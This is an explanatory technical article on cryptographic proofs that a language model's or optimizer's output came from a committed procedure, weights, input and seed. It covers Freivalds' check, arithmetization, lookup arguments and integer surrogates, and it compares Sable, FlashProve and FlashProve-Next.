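# Proving that a recommendation came from a stated model or optimizer, and what the proof says about its quality

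## What it means to prove that an output came from a stated procedure

Verifiable computing is a branch of cryptography that lets one party run a calculation and convince another that the result is genuine, without the second party repeating the calculation. Applied to a recommendation from a machine-learning model or an optimizer (a program that searches for the best plan within given constraints), it yields a proof of provenance, which shows that a stated procedure produces that output from a stated input. The theory dates from the 1980s and the first working systems from about 2012.

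Suppose a hospital pays an outside company for dosing advice. The hospital sends a patient's measurements, and the company returns a dose of 40 mg and says that version 3 of its model produced it. The hospital cannot repeat the calculation without the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The company keeps them secret because they are what it sells. A haulage firm is in a similar position when it receives a delivery plan and is told that a particular commercial optimizer computed it.

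Such a note can be false without anyone having lied. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a 2015 survey by Walfish and Blumberg, lists misconfiguration, corrupted data and faulty hardware alongside malice, and notes that a customer who sees only a black box is unlikely to notice any of them. The older remedies all depend on some assumption. Running the same job on several machines and comparing the answers works if the machines fail independently, but cloud machines tend to share hardware and software. (The hospital could not do this anyway, since only the company holds the weights.) Auditing a small sample of answers will probably miss a provider's errors unless they are frequent. Trusted hardware, meaning chips that sign a record of the software they run, requires trust in the chip and its maker. A proof needs far fewer assumptions about what might have gone wrong, because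 the verifier only has to check that the proof is valid.

Walfish and Blumberg state the claim to be proved as "this program, when executed on this input, produces that output". In the simplest setting, whoever checks the proof knows the program, the output, and either the input or a fingerprint of it. If the model's weights are secret, the proof also needs a commitment.

### The terms of the guarantee

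The company is the prover, which runs the procedure and argues that it did so. The hospital is the verifier, which checks the argument with much less computation. In the standard textbook, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2022) requires any protocol between them to have completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover succeeds. If version 3 really yields 40 mg on these measurements and the company follows the protocol, the hospital accepts. Soundness means that a dishonest prover almost always fails. The soundness error is the greatest probability that the verifier accepts a false statement. If it is one in a million and the model actually yields 60 mg, the company can convince the hospital that it yields 40 mg in at most one attempt per million on average, whatever strategy it uses.

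That probability comes from random choices the verifier makes during the check and doesn't depend on how honest companies usually are. It differs from the chance that a statement which passed is false, because that chance also depends on how often provers try to cheat.

In the strict sense, cryptographers call a protocol a proof if it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and an argument if it is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. In an argument system, convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one would mean breaking some cryptographic scheme. For example, a protocol is an argument if it relies on a hash function, which condenses any file to a short string so that nobody can in practice find two files with the same string. A prover with unlimited time could find such a pair and cheat. People usually call the output of both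 kinds of system a proof.

A commitment is a short string that keeps the owner of a piece of data from later changing the data unnoticed. The company might publish a hash of its weight file in January. When it answers the hospital in June, it proves that the weights that produced the 40 mg recommendation match that hash.

A proof can show that an output came from a stated model without revealing the model's weights if the protocol is zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. Thaler illustrates this with a password. Alice publishes the hash of a random password and later wants to convince Bob that she published it. Sending him the password would let him impersonate her. She can instead prove in zero knowledge that she knows a password with that hash, which convinces Bob without giving him anything he could reuse.

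These protocols do their arithmetic in a finite field. They use the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, and replace every result with its remainder after division by p. For example, 2 × 3² + 4 is 22, which becomes 5 modulo 17. Division also works. Dividing 4 by 3 modulo 5 gives 3, because 3 × 3 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5.

### Why checking can cost less than computing

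One multiplication is enough to check the claim that 8051 = 83 × 97. Finding the factors by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, and the gap widens fast as the number gets longer. Cryptographers call the two factors a witness, meaning extra values that the prover supplies to make a claim easy to check. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) gives other problems where a witness makes checking easy, including linear programming, which is widely used in commercial optimization.

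Factoring is a convenient case, though, because the answer can be checked on its own, while the figure of 40 mg cannot. For some yes-or-no questions, only a "yes" is known to be easy to check. A path that visits every point of a network once is easy to verify, but Wang (2025) notes in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* that nobody knows of a short certificate that no such path exists. Multiplying 83 by 97 also shows only that the factors are correct, not who found them or how, and the hospital is asking about the method behind its figure.

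Randomness lets a verifier check some computations without redoing them. The textbook example is matrix multiplication, which is also most of the work in running a neural network. In 1977 Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C of two n × n matrices A and B without multiplying them. In Thaler's version, the verifier draws a random r from a field of p elements, forms the vector x = (r, r², …, rⁿ), and compares Cx with A(Bx). If C is correct, the two agree for every r. If any entry of C is wrong, they agree for at most n of the p possible values of r, because two different polynomials of degree at most n coincide at no more than n points. The soundness error is therefore at most n/p.

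This example uses arithmetic modulo 101. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The verifier draws r = 3, so x = (3, 9), and finds that A(Bx) = (53, 74) while Cx = (53, 83). Because the two differ, the verifier rejects C. It would have missed this error only if it had drawn r = 0.

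The verifier must draw r after receiving C. A prover who knew beforehand that r would be 3 could have sent (40, 51) as the bottom row, which is wrong in both entries and still passes, because 40 × 3 + 51 × 9 and 43 × 3 + 50 × 9 both equal 579. An interactive proof is a longer exchange on the same principle, in which the verifier sends a series of unpredictable challenges and the prover has to keep its answers consistent. The record of the exchange is convincing only to the party that issued the challenges, because a regulator who later reads the hospital's transcript cannot tell whether the company knew the challenges in advance.

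Freivalds' check saves more work as the matrices grow. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs about 69 billion multiplications and Freivalds' check about 50 million. With a prime near 2⁶¹, a wrong product passes with a probability below 2 in 10¹⁵. Using a larger field or repeating the check makes this error smaller. Formal definitions allow an error of up to 1/3 because repetition shrinks it so quickly. If a protocol never rejects a true statement, a verifier who runs it 81 times with fresh randomness, and accepts only if every run passes, reduces the error from 1/3 to below 2⁻¹²⁸.

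Freivalds' check covers a single matrix multiplication, and the verifier has to hold both matrices. Proving an entire model's computation or an optimizer's whole run takes a protocol for general computations, which is useful only if both the prover and the verifier can run it in a reasonable time. Goldreich calls an interactive proof doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time. The prover should do little more work than the computation itself, and the verifier should do far less, only slightly more than reading the input.

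Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) concede in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of the 2008 paper that introduced the idea, that it looks puzzling at first. If the honest prover needs only polynomial time, a verifier with polynomial time could do the computation alone. Delegation is still useful because two polynomial running times can differ greatly, so the prover may need a data centre while the verifier needs only a phone.

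The formal definition is more lenient towards the prover than the plain-terms version. Polynomial time means only that the prover's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, so a prover that takes a million times as long as the bare computation still qualifies. *Spain*, a 2026 paper by DeStefano, Golub and colleagues on a proof system for numerical calculations, puts the usual overhead at 100,000 to a million times, including in deployed systems.

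### From 1985 to working systems

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced interactive proofs in 1985. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau added arguments in 1986. Within a few years, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir had shown that an interactive proof exists for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. This result is known as IP = PSPACE. Its protocol was impractical for checking other people's computers because the honest prover needs exponential time, as Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum note in *Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation*. Some of the literature called the prover Merlin, after the magician, and assumed it could compute anything.

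The 2008 paper "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", by Goldwasser and colleagues, introduced a protocol now known as GKR. It checks a layered calculation one layer at a time, and an honest prover needs only polynomial time. The verifier saves the most work when there are few layers relative to the total amount of computation. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built the first implementation in 2012. By 2015, Walfish and Blumberg had compared ten systems, some based on GKR and others on competing theories. They called the results "basically toys", despite reporting trillion-fold speed-ups over naive implementations of the theory.

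Cryptocurrencies then became the technique's main market. In a traditional blockchain, every computer in the network re-executes every transaction. A succinct proof lets one computer execute the transactions while the others check a short string. Work on proofs for neural networks began in 2017 with SafetyNets, a system by Ghodsi, Gu and Garg. DeStefano and colleagues have since tested their own system on fluid simulations, linear programs and the language model GPT-2.

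### Running a program and having the right program

All these systems guarantee that the prover executed the agreed computation. DeStefano and colleagues call this guarantee execution integrity and describe it as "orthogonal to program verification". Program verification shows that a program meets its specification, and either guarantee can hold without the other.

Suppose version 3 of the dosing model comes with a conversion script that treats weights in pounds as kilograms, and the company has committed to the script and model together. The company runs both faithfully and gets 40 mg. Its proof is valid, and by completeness the hospital must accept it, although the patient should have received about half that dose. Now suppose instead that logicians have proved that a dosing program can never recommend more than the licensed maximum. Their proof doesn't assure the hospital that the company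 ran that program on this patient's measurements, or that it ran any program at all.

Quality claims, meaning claims about how good a recommendation is, are also separate from provenance. Examples are "the model is right in 95% of cases" and "no permitted delivery plan is cheaper". The statement behind a proof of provenance names only a procedure, an input and an output.

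## Writing down exactly what is to be proved

When the recommendation comes from a language model, the procedure, the input and the output all need careful definition. The model may give different answers to the same question, and its input usually includes instructions that the customer never sees. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof system for language models with public weights, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where the procedure F produces the output y from the weights W, the input x and a random seed r. If the provider can choose any of these freely, a valid proof may be worth very little.

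Suppose the dosing company's model is a language model that replies in sentences. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the tokens so far to score every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and appends it. It stops when it picks a special stop token or reaches a length limit. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score. Otherwise it picks at random, and a setting called the temperature determines how strongly high scores are favoured.

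### The five parts of the statement

F is everything between prompt and reply except the weights: the network's layers, how it rounds numbers, and the rules for picking tokens and stopping. Someone has to publish it before the first request. In Sable, this means publishing a digest (a hash) of every constant outside the weights, including the lookup tables that replace functions such as the exponential. Solberg warns that the customer must not take this digest from the server, because a server that supplies the digest also chooses the tables, and could use them to change the model's answers without changing the weights.

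F must also give the same result every time it runs. Ordinary floating-point inference does not, so Sable's proof covers an integer surrogate, a version of the model that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. An optimizer's results can also vary. If the haulage firm's optimizer stops after 60 seconds, its plan depends on the machine's speed as well as on the orders and the seed. Limiting the number of search steps instead would avoid this.

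The statement includes the weights W only as a commitment, which the provider has to publish before the request arrives. Without this commitment, the provider would prove only that some weights exist for which F yields 40 mg, and it could probably find such weights for almost any dose.

The hospital fixes the input x when it sends the patient's measurements. Providers usually put a system prompt (standing instructions) in front of the customer's text. If x means "whatever the model read", the company could add an instruction to recommend doses 20% above the guideline and still produce a valid proof. In Sable, the client converts the text to tokens itself and must receive the full sequence, including the system prompt. The client checks the proof against that sequence, so a proof made with a hidden prefix fails.

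Many companies regard their system prompts as trade secrets. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for commercial models with secret weights, has the provider commit to the hidden prompt together with the weights. A customer then knows that the provider used the committed prompt, but not what it contains. If the prompt already included an instruction to recommend overdoses when the provider committed to it, the proof would still pass.

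The seed r matters whenever the model draws tokens at random. Suppose the next token is the dose, and the model gives "40", "50" and "60" the whole-number weights 6, 3 and 1. Sable hashes the seed with the token's position to get a pseudorandom number and scales it to the range 0 to 9. A result from 0 to 5 yields "40", 6 to 8 yields "50", and 9 yields "60". Once the seed is known, the server can't choose the token. But a company that picks its own seed can try different seeds until it gets "60", which takes about ten tries on average, and the proof will still be valid.

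To prevent this, Solberg has the client send a nonce, a fresh random string of 256 bits, with its request. The seed is a hash of that nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding policy. The server could still refuse to answer until a new nonce gives a favorable seed. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or release the nonce only once the server is bound to answer. FlashProve-Next also uses a nonce from the provider, and Song concedes that the system does not stop a provider from trying many nonces of its own. The problem does not arise under greedy decoding, which does not use the seed.

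The last part of the statement is the output y, and the statement has to cover where y ends as well as what it says. Suppose the full reply is "Give 40 mg. Halve the dose if kidney function is poor." If a server sends only the first sentence, the model still produced each of those tokens in that order. Sable therefore includes the stopping rule in the statement. No token before the last may be a stop token, and the last token must either be a stop token or fall exactly at the length limit. The limit is part of the published decoding policy, because a server that could set it afterwards could cut the reply anywhere.

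### From a commitment to a known model

Customers know models by name, such as "version 3" or "Llama 4", but a commitment identifies a specific file of weights. Anthropic's public pledge to develop provable inference, quoted in *AViD Workshop 2026*, likewise promises outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights". The proof shows that the reply came from the committed file. Showing that this file is the model the customer knows by name requires a separate step, and the method depends on whether the weights are public.

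With open weights, anyone can check the commitment in the registry. For Sable, they download the published weights, run a published program that converts them to 8-bit whole numbers, compute the commitment and compare it with the registered one. Solberg points out that people then don't have to trust the registry beyond that recomputation. The same check confirms that every converted weight lies between −127 and 127, which Sable's soundness theorem assumes.

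It also shows which version of the model the provider committed to. Compressed copies of a well-known model circulate under its name, and they can answer differently from the original. According to Solberg, the developers of Anthropic's prototype FlashProve tested it on a third party's 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. A proof against a commitment to that release is evidence about the compressed model, not the weights in their original precision. FlashProve's commitment also hides the weights. Commitments of this kind generally mix in secret randomness, so an outsider with only the public weights cannot recompute the commitment unless the provider reveals the randomness.

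If the weights are closed, the hospital cannot recompute anything. The company could commit to a model that is cheaper to run and call it version 3, or give each customer a different commitment under the same name, and every proof would still be valid. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) calls the guarantee "commitment-relative" because it ties the output to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model.

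A public registry with dated entries deals with the second trick, because all customers can see the same commitment for version 3 and when the company replaced it. The registry does not deal with the first trick, so an auditor also has to receive the weight file (and any secret randomness), compute the commitment and vouch that it belongs to the model under that name. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proposed uses include letting regulators enforce that providers serve only approved models. To do this, a regulator would need a list of approved commitments, and someone would have to examine the models behind them.

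Outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the model the provider serves, as Pogorelec (2026) observes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proofs could solve this problem without anyone handing over the weights. The evaluator would demand a proof with every test answer, and the hospital would check the proof for its 40 mg dose against the same commitment. The test results would then apply to the weights that produced the dose. The procedure and any hidden prompt would have to match too, since the same weights can behave differently under other instructions.

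Gong and colleagues show that even then, a valid proof does not establish how much computation the provider spent, or that a private model is as capable as its declared size suggests.

### What Sable, FlashProve and FlashProve-Next prove

Three systems from November 2026 all offer proofs of a language model's output, but the statements they prove differ a good deal.

Sable has the most complete statement. One proof covers every token of the reply, the random draws and the stopping rule, for sequences of up to 16,384 tokens in Solberg's tests. The server first generates the reply one token at a time, then runs the prompt and reply through the model again in a single pass. The scores for each token depend only on the tokens before it, so they are the same in this pass as during generation. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens and a reply of 97, the pass covers 4,096 positions, because the last token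 is not needed as input. The proof shows that the server computed this pass correctly and that the scores and the seed determine each of the 97 tokens in the reply. However, Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights, so the dosing company could not use the system as it stands.

FlashProve keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that such proofs let a provider commit to a model and "prove that each response was produced by that model". Pogorelec also describes a proof that one model generated "one specific reply". Solberg describes a narrower default setting, in which a proof checks only one token, the greedy choice after a window of 1,024 tokens. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method (not the Llama model of the same name), also says that FlashProve proves one next token after a prompt of that length.

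The difference matters to anyone relying on a whole answer. A proof that "40" is the model's top choice after "The recommended dose is" does not show that the model wrote those four words, or what it would have written after "40". In principle, a provider could prove a greedy reply of 200 tokens with 200 such proofs, one for each token.

FlashProve also has an optional setting that, according to Solberg, checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser criterion than greedy choice. More than one reply to the same prompt can then pass, so the provider has some choice over which to send. Solberg adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply. A hospital using this setting could therefore receive "Give 40 mg." with a valid proof and never see the warning about kidneys.

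It can also be hard to tell which statement a system's software checks. FlashProve's developers stated and proved the protocol's properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that the team does not promise that all three agree. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to read those definitions and decide whether they describe the claim the customer cares about.

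FlashProve-Next is by Song, an independent researcher, and is not an Anthropic product despite its name. Song wants to leave the provider's normal floating-point software unchanged, so the system cannot require every number to match exactly. Instead, the provider must prove that it holds a record of a computation that produced the reply under the committed configuration, and that two fractions are below public thresholds: the share of the computation, weighted by compute used, that falls outside the permitted rounding error, and the share of generated tokens that break the sampling rule.

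Both thresholds are 50% by default. Song acknowledges that a provider can therefore skip just under half of the committed work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still be accepted. The thresholds are high because the proof checks only a random sample. At 50%, the system draws 105 items from each of three pools. If half the items in a pool are bad, the chance that all 105 picks miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the risk stays small even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. Lowering the thresholds to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the resources needed for the proof by about 6.6.

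Song chose the defaults with common ways of saving money in mind, such as sending a request to a cheaper model. That makes practically all of the computation bad, far above the threshold. Some contrived shortcuts make much less of it bad. Song estimates that one could avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt while only about 4% of the computation counts as bad. Song leaves this shortcut outside the guarantee.

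These thresholds suit a customer who mainly wants to know whether the provider is running the model it charges for. They don't suit the hospital, because a customer who will act on one number in a reply needs a statement that covers every token. In a reply of 30 tokens, changing "40" to "60" alters about 3% of the tokens, and the statement remains true. Song lists such small tampering among the things the system is not guaranteed to catch. A FlashProve-Next proof also does not show that the data returned by outside tools is true. If the model looks up the patient's weight in a database and the entry is wrong, the proof is still valid.

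### A checklist for reading a statement

- **Procedure.** Who published the exact definition of F, including its tables, number formats and length limit? It should not be the server that answers the request.
- **Weights.** Who has recomputed the commitment from a known file, or inspected the file behind it? For a closed model, ask for the auditor's name and the date of the registry entry.
- **Input.** Does the verifier have every token the model read? If part of the input is secret, find out who has read it.
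- **Seed.** Did the customer contribute randomness that the provider could not predict, and does anyone count refusals and retries?
- **Output.** Does one proof cover the whole reply and its ending, or only the next token?
- **Tolerance.** How much of the computation, and how many tokens, could be wrong while the statement stays true?
- **Software.** Who has compared the written statement with what the verifier program checks?

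## Turning the procedure into exact equations

Proof systems work on equations rather than programs, so the procedure F must first be translated into equations over a finite field, a step called arithmetization. The prover then shows that it knows values that satisfy all of the equations. Arithmetizing a neural network usually means changing the model as well, so the proof covers a close copy rather than the original.

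### Rank-one constraints

A common format is the rank-one constraint, in which the product of two linear expressions must equal a third. DeStefano and colleagues illustrate it with a function that takes x, y and z and returns (x² − 4)(y + 3z) − 2. The function multiplies unknown quantities twice, so it needs two constraints, and the result of the first step becomes an extra variable w:

- x · x = w + 4
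- w · (y + 3z) = output + 2

For x = 3, y = 2 and z = −1, the prover fills in w = 5 and an output of −7, which satisfy both equations. The value of w is part of the witness. Additions and multiplications by constants need no separate constraints because they fit inside the linear expressions. Loops must be written out in full, so a loop of 100 steps becomes 100 copies of the equations for one step.

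Comparisons are much harder to express, because a finite field has no order. Modulo 97, −2 and 95 are the same number, so it makes no sense to ask whether that number is negative.

Suppose a shop's program recommends an item if 3a + 2b is at least 10, where a and b are whole-number scores from 0 to 5. The difference 3a + 2b − 10 then lies between −10 and 15. It is non-negative exactly when it can be written with four binary digits, so the prover supplies four digits t₀ to t₃ that satisfy five equations modulo 97:

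- tᵢ · (1 − tᵢ) = 0 for each of the four digits, which forces each to be 0 or 1
- t₀ + 2t₁ + 4t₂ + 8t₃ = 3a + 2b − 10

With a = 3 and b = 2, the difference is 3, and the digits t₀ = t₁ = 1 and t₂ = t₃ = 0 satisfy all the equations. With a = 2 and b = 1, the difference is −2, which is 95 modulo 97. Four binary digits can represent at most 15, so no witness exists and the shop cannot prove that its program recommended the item.

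One comparison has therefore added four variables and five equations. Comparing k-bit numbers takes k extra variables and k + 1 equations, by DeStefano and colleagues' count, while a processor does it in a single instruction. The number of binary digits also has to be right. With three digits, the shop could not justify recommending an item that scores 5 on both counts. Seven digits could represent numbers up to 127, which is more than the prime, so 95 (1011111 in binary) would fit and the false recommendation would pass.

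These equations can only prove that the program recommends the item. To cover both outcomes, we let r be 1 if the program recommends the item and 0 if it does not. We add the equation r · (1 − r) = 0 and replace the last equation above with (2r − 1) · (3a + 2b − 10) = t₀ + 2t₁ + 4t₂ + 8t₃ + 1 − r. For a = 2 and b = 1, the equations are solved by r = 0 with t₀ = 1 and the other digits 0, and there is still no solution with r = 1.

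For whole-number division, the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder. One equation checks that quotient × divisor + remainder equals the original number, and some comparisons check that the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

In Qwen2.5-32B, the open model that Solberg uses as a running example, passing one token through a single 5,120 by 27,648 weight matrix takes about 142 million multiplications. DeStefano and colleagues put the practical limit for a single machine at roughly 537 million constraints. Efficient systems therefore check each matrix product as a whole, using methods related to Freivalds' check. The steps between the matrix products, such as rounding, comparisons, and functions like the exponential, still have to be handled.

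### Lookup tables

A polynomial can approximate the exponential, but a good approximation over a wide range needs many terms. Many systems use a lookup table instead. The table lists every permitted input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table.

A technique called LogUp does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looked up 4, 9 and 4 again. It reports how often it used each entry, and the verifier's random number Z turns the claim into an equation:

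1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) + 1/(Z − 4) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

If the prover had looked up 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no set of counts on the right could match it except at a few unlucky values of Z. For a table of pairs, each input u and output v first become the single value u + βv, where β is a second random number. The prover can also prove the sums, so the verifier doesn't add up the fractions itself.

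Sable, Solberg's system for open-weight models, uses lookups for softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. The prover subtracts each score from the highest one and looks up the exponential of minus that difference, multiplied by 1,024 and rounded. For differences of 0, 1 and 2, the entries are 1,024, 377 and 139. They add up to 1,540, so the highest score gets a weight of 1,024/1,540, or 0.665, which agrees with the exact softmax to three decimal places. A score more than about 7.6 below the highest gets a weight of exactly zero. The table has no negative inputs, so the lookups also show that no score exceeds the claimed maximum.

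Tables also reduce the number of equations needed for comparisons. Sable's table has 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million, and some of them list the numbers that fit in a given number of bits. One lookup replaces the binary digits a comparison would otherwise need. To show that a token has the highest score under greedy decoding, Sable compares its score with that of every token in a vocabulary of 152,064, using one lookup per comparison. With 24 binary digits per comparison, the same check would take about 3.8 million equations.

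Rounding works in a similar way. To show that 1,000/16 rounds to 63, the prover shows that 1,000 + 8 − 16 × 63 is between 0 and 15, inclusive. The expression equals 0 for 63, 16 for 62 and −16 for 64, so only 63 passes.

DeStefano and colleagues say that tables beat constraints for numerical work only if they are small, with around 256 entries, or have a special algebraic structure. Sable's table is far larger, but a proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 108 billion lookups, so the table adds very little work per lookup. A program that used each function only a few times would not benefit in the same way.

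The tables themselves seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) tested tables of 65,536 entries for softmax, GELU and two other functions used in language models. The average relative error was 0.026% for GELU and smaller for the other functions where relative error is meaningful. Across six combinations of model and text, the effect on the models' predictions was too small to measure. The models were small by current standards, with up to about a billion parameters.

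### Equations that are true only modulo the prime

An equation can hold in a finite field and be false for ordinary whole numbers. For example, 4 × 76 = 13 modulo 97, because 304 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 97. A prover could exploit this to claim that 13 divided by 4 is exactly 76. Ruling this out requires limits on the size of every number involved.

Earlier systems such as zkLLM avoid most of the difficulty by using primes of about 250 bits, which leave room for any value in the calculation. Sable uses a 31-bit prime, p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion, because numbers of that size fit in one machine word, which makes the prover faster. The values in a language model come close to this limit. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 529 million, and the total in a softmax over a million tokens can exceed a billion.

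Solberg solves this by attaching range checks to every equation, which ensure that the two sides, as whole numbers, differ by less than p. If the equation holds modulo p, the difference is a multiple of p. The only multiple that small is zero, so the equation also holds for whole numbers.

Leaving out one of these checks can let a false step through. Before a table lookup, the model rescales a number by a power of two so that it lies between 16,384 and 65,535. For 130,050, the correct choice is to divide by 4, which gives 32,512 after rounding down. But 130,050 × 16,384 is p + 32,767, so modulo p it equals 32,767, which is also in the permitted range. Without a further check, a prover could claim to have multiplied by 16,384, and the model would continue with a badly wrong scale. Sable therefore allows such a multiplication only for numbers below 65,536. When Solberg tested a forged proof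 of this kind, the verifier rejected it, but accepted it once the check was removed from both programs.

The lookup argument has a similar weakness. If a prover looks up the forbidden value 5 exactly 97 times, those fractions add up to 97/(Z − 5), which is zero modulo 97, so the check misses them. This is a practical concern for Sable because a proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half of p, and counts each group separately.

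### Why most systems prove a whole-number model

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

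Graphics processors add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests the server handles together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores from run to run. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and Solberg points out that a single changed choice affects every later token.

A provider could fix the order of operations and prove every floating-point rounding exactly, but the equations would have to reproduce the processor's circuits bit by bit. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the matrix products for one token in one block of a 14-billion-parameter model would take about 34 hours this way, compared with 95 seconds using whole-number arithmetic.

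Most systems therefore prove an integer surrogate. A program builds it by multiplying the weights by a power of two and rounding them. With a factor of 256, the weights 0.31 and −0.08 become 79 and −20. Sable gives each column of its 8-bit weight matrices a separate power-of-two scale. It also rounds the inputs of each matrix product to 8 bits, adds up the products exactly, and then applies the scales. Exact sums are the same in any order, so the surrogate always gives the same result.

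The conversion also sets a range for the values at each step, based on a sample of text. If an input pushes a value outside its range, the surrogate's output is undefined and the honest prover has to stop. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 long sequences designed to cause one. Someone who knows the weights might still find such an input, and a server could then refuse to answer that prompt.

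### What the whole-number model costs in accuracy

Solberg compared Sable's surrogates with the original 16-bit models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and on two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Model | Same greedy token as the original | Change in perplexity | MMLU, original → surrogate | GSM8K, original → surrogate |
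|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | +8.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | +6.6% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | +1.9% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

The first column makes the surrogate look worse than it is, because text can often continue in several reasonable ways and a different token is not necessarily a worse one. Qwen2.5-32B predicts the next token correctly 62.0% of the time and its surrogate 60.4%, although the two disagree at almost 14% of positions. The surrogates of the Qwen3 models score within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K.

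Small rounding errors can also change how a model answers. On GSM8K, the surrogate of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Answers in that style were wrong more often, and Solberg attributes most of this surrogate's drop in accuracy on the test to the change in style.

A standard 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original at 95.5% of positions, and its perplexity is only 0.7% higher, so using 8-bit numbers does not in itself explain the loss. Solberg made individual steps of the surrogate more precise to see which ones mattered. Computing softmax in full precision recovered none of the gap, which fits Wang's results on tables. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys, from which the model computes its attention scores, recovered 37% of the gap but would make the proof at least 30%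 slower. The rest of the gap remains unexplained.

FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, also proves an integer surrogate. Solberg reports that the surrogate's greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another, and that FlashProve's developers give no results on tests such as MMLU. FlashProve converts a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, so these figures don't show that its conversion is better than Sable's.

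A provider can use a surrogate in two ways. It can serve the original model and try to prove each reply with the surrogate, but then it sometimes has no valid proof for an honest reply. Song considers this a fundamental flaw, partly because each missing proof also reveals something about the model's hidden values. The provider can instead serve the surrogate itself, so that customers receive exactly what the proof covers. Solberg wrote software that does this, and it generates text about as fast as standard 8-bit software for a single request and at 79% of the speed for 32 simultaneous requests. However, if the hospital's doctors validated the original dosing model, they would have to repeat the validation on the surrogate.

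### Proving that each step is nearly right

The alternative is to accept rounding in numerical programs and prove that every step is correct within a stated tolerance. DeStefano and colleagues' system, Spain, treats a constraint as satisfied if its two sides differ by at most a small number ε. The constraints apply to fractions, which have an order, unlike the elements of a finite field.

This lets a comparison use one variable and one equation instead of a whole set of binary digits. To show that 3a + 2b is at least 10, the prover supplies a number t whose square is within ε of 3a + 2b − 10. If the difference is 3, t = 1.7320508 works for a suitable ε. If it is −2, no such number exists, because squares are never negative. The same method fails in an ordinary finite field, where negative numbers can have square roots. Modulo 97, for example, 17² = 289 leaves a remainder of 95, which is equivalent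 to −2.

Spain must still do its final check in a finite field because the underlying protocol requires one. The prover first commits to all its values as fractions and states the sum of the squared errors over all constraints. The verifier checks that this sum is at most ε², which guarantees that no single error exceeds ε. The verifier then picks a large random prime, and the prover shows that the stated sum is correct modulo that prime. A false sum would pass only if the prime divided the discrepancy, which the prover could not arrange because it committed to its values before the verifier picked the prime.

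Because the check adds up the errors from all the constraints, an honest prover must compute more precisely than the error bound ε it proves. With m constraints, an error of at most ε/√m in each is enough. In a fluid simulation with up to 2²⁶ constraints and ε = 2⁻³⁴, that limit is 2⁻⁴⁷, which double-precision arithmetic can meet.

Division and square roots also take one constraint each, so Spain can use division to approximate the exponential by a ratio of two polynomials. A ratio of two fourth-degree polynomials stays within 0.01 of the exponential from −8.11 to 2.84, while the fourth-degree Taylor polynomial stays that close only from −1.07 to 1.00. For GPT-2 with 32 input tokens, Spain needs about 42 million constraints. DeStefano and colleagues estimate that an encoding of exact floating-point arithmetic would need 22.6 billion.

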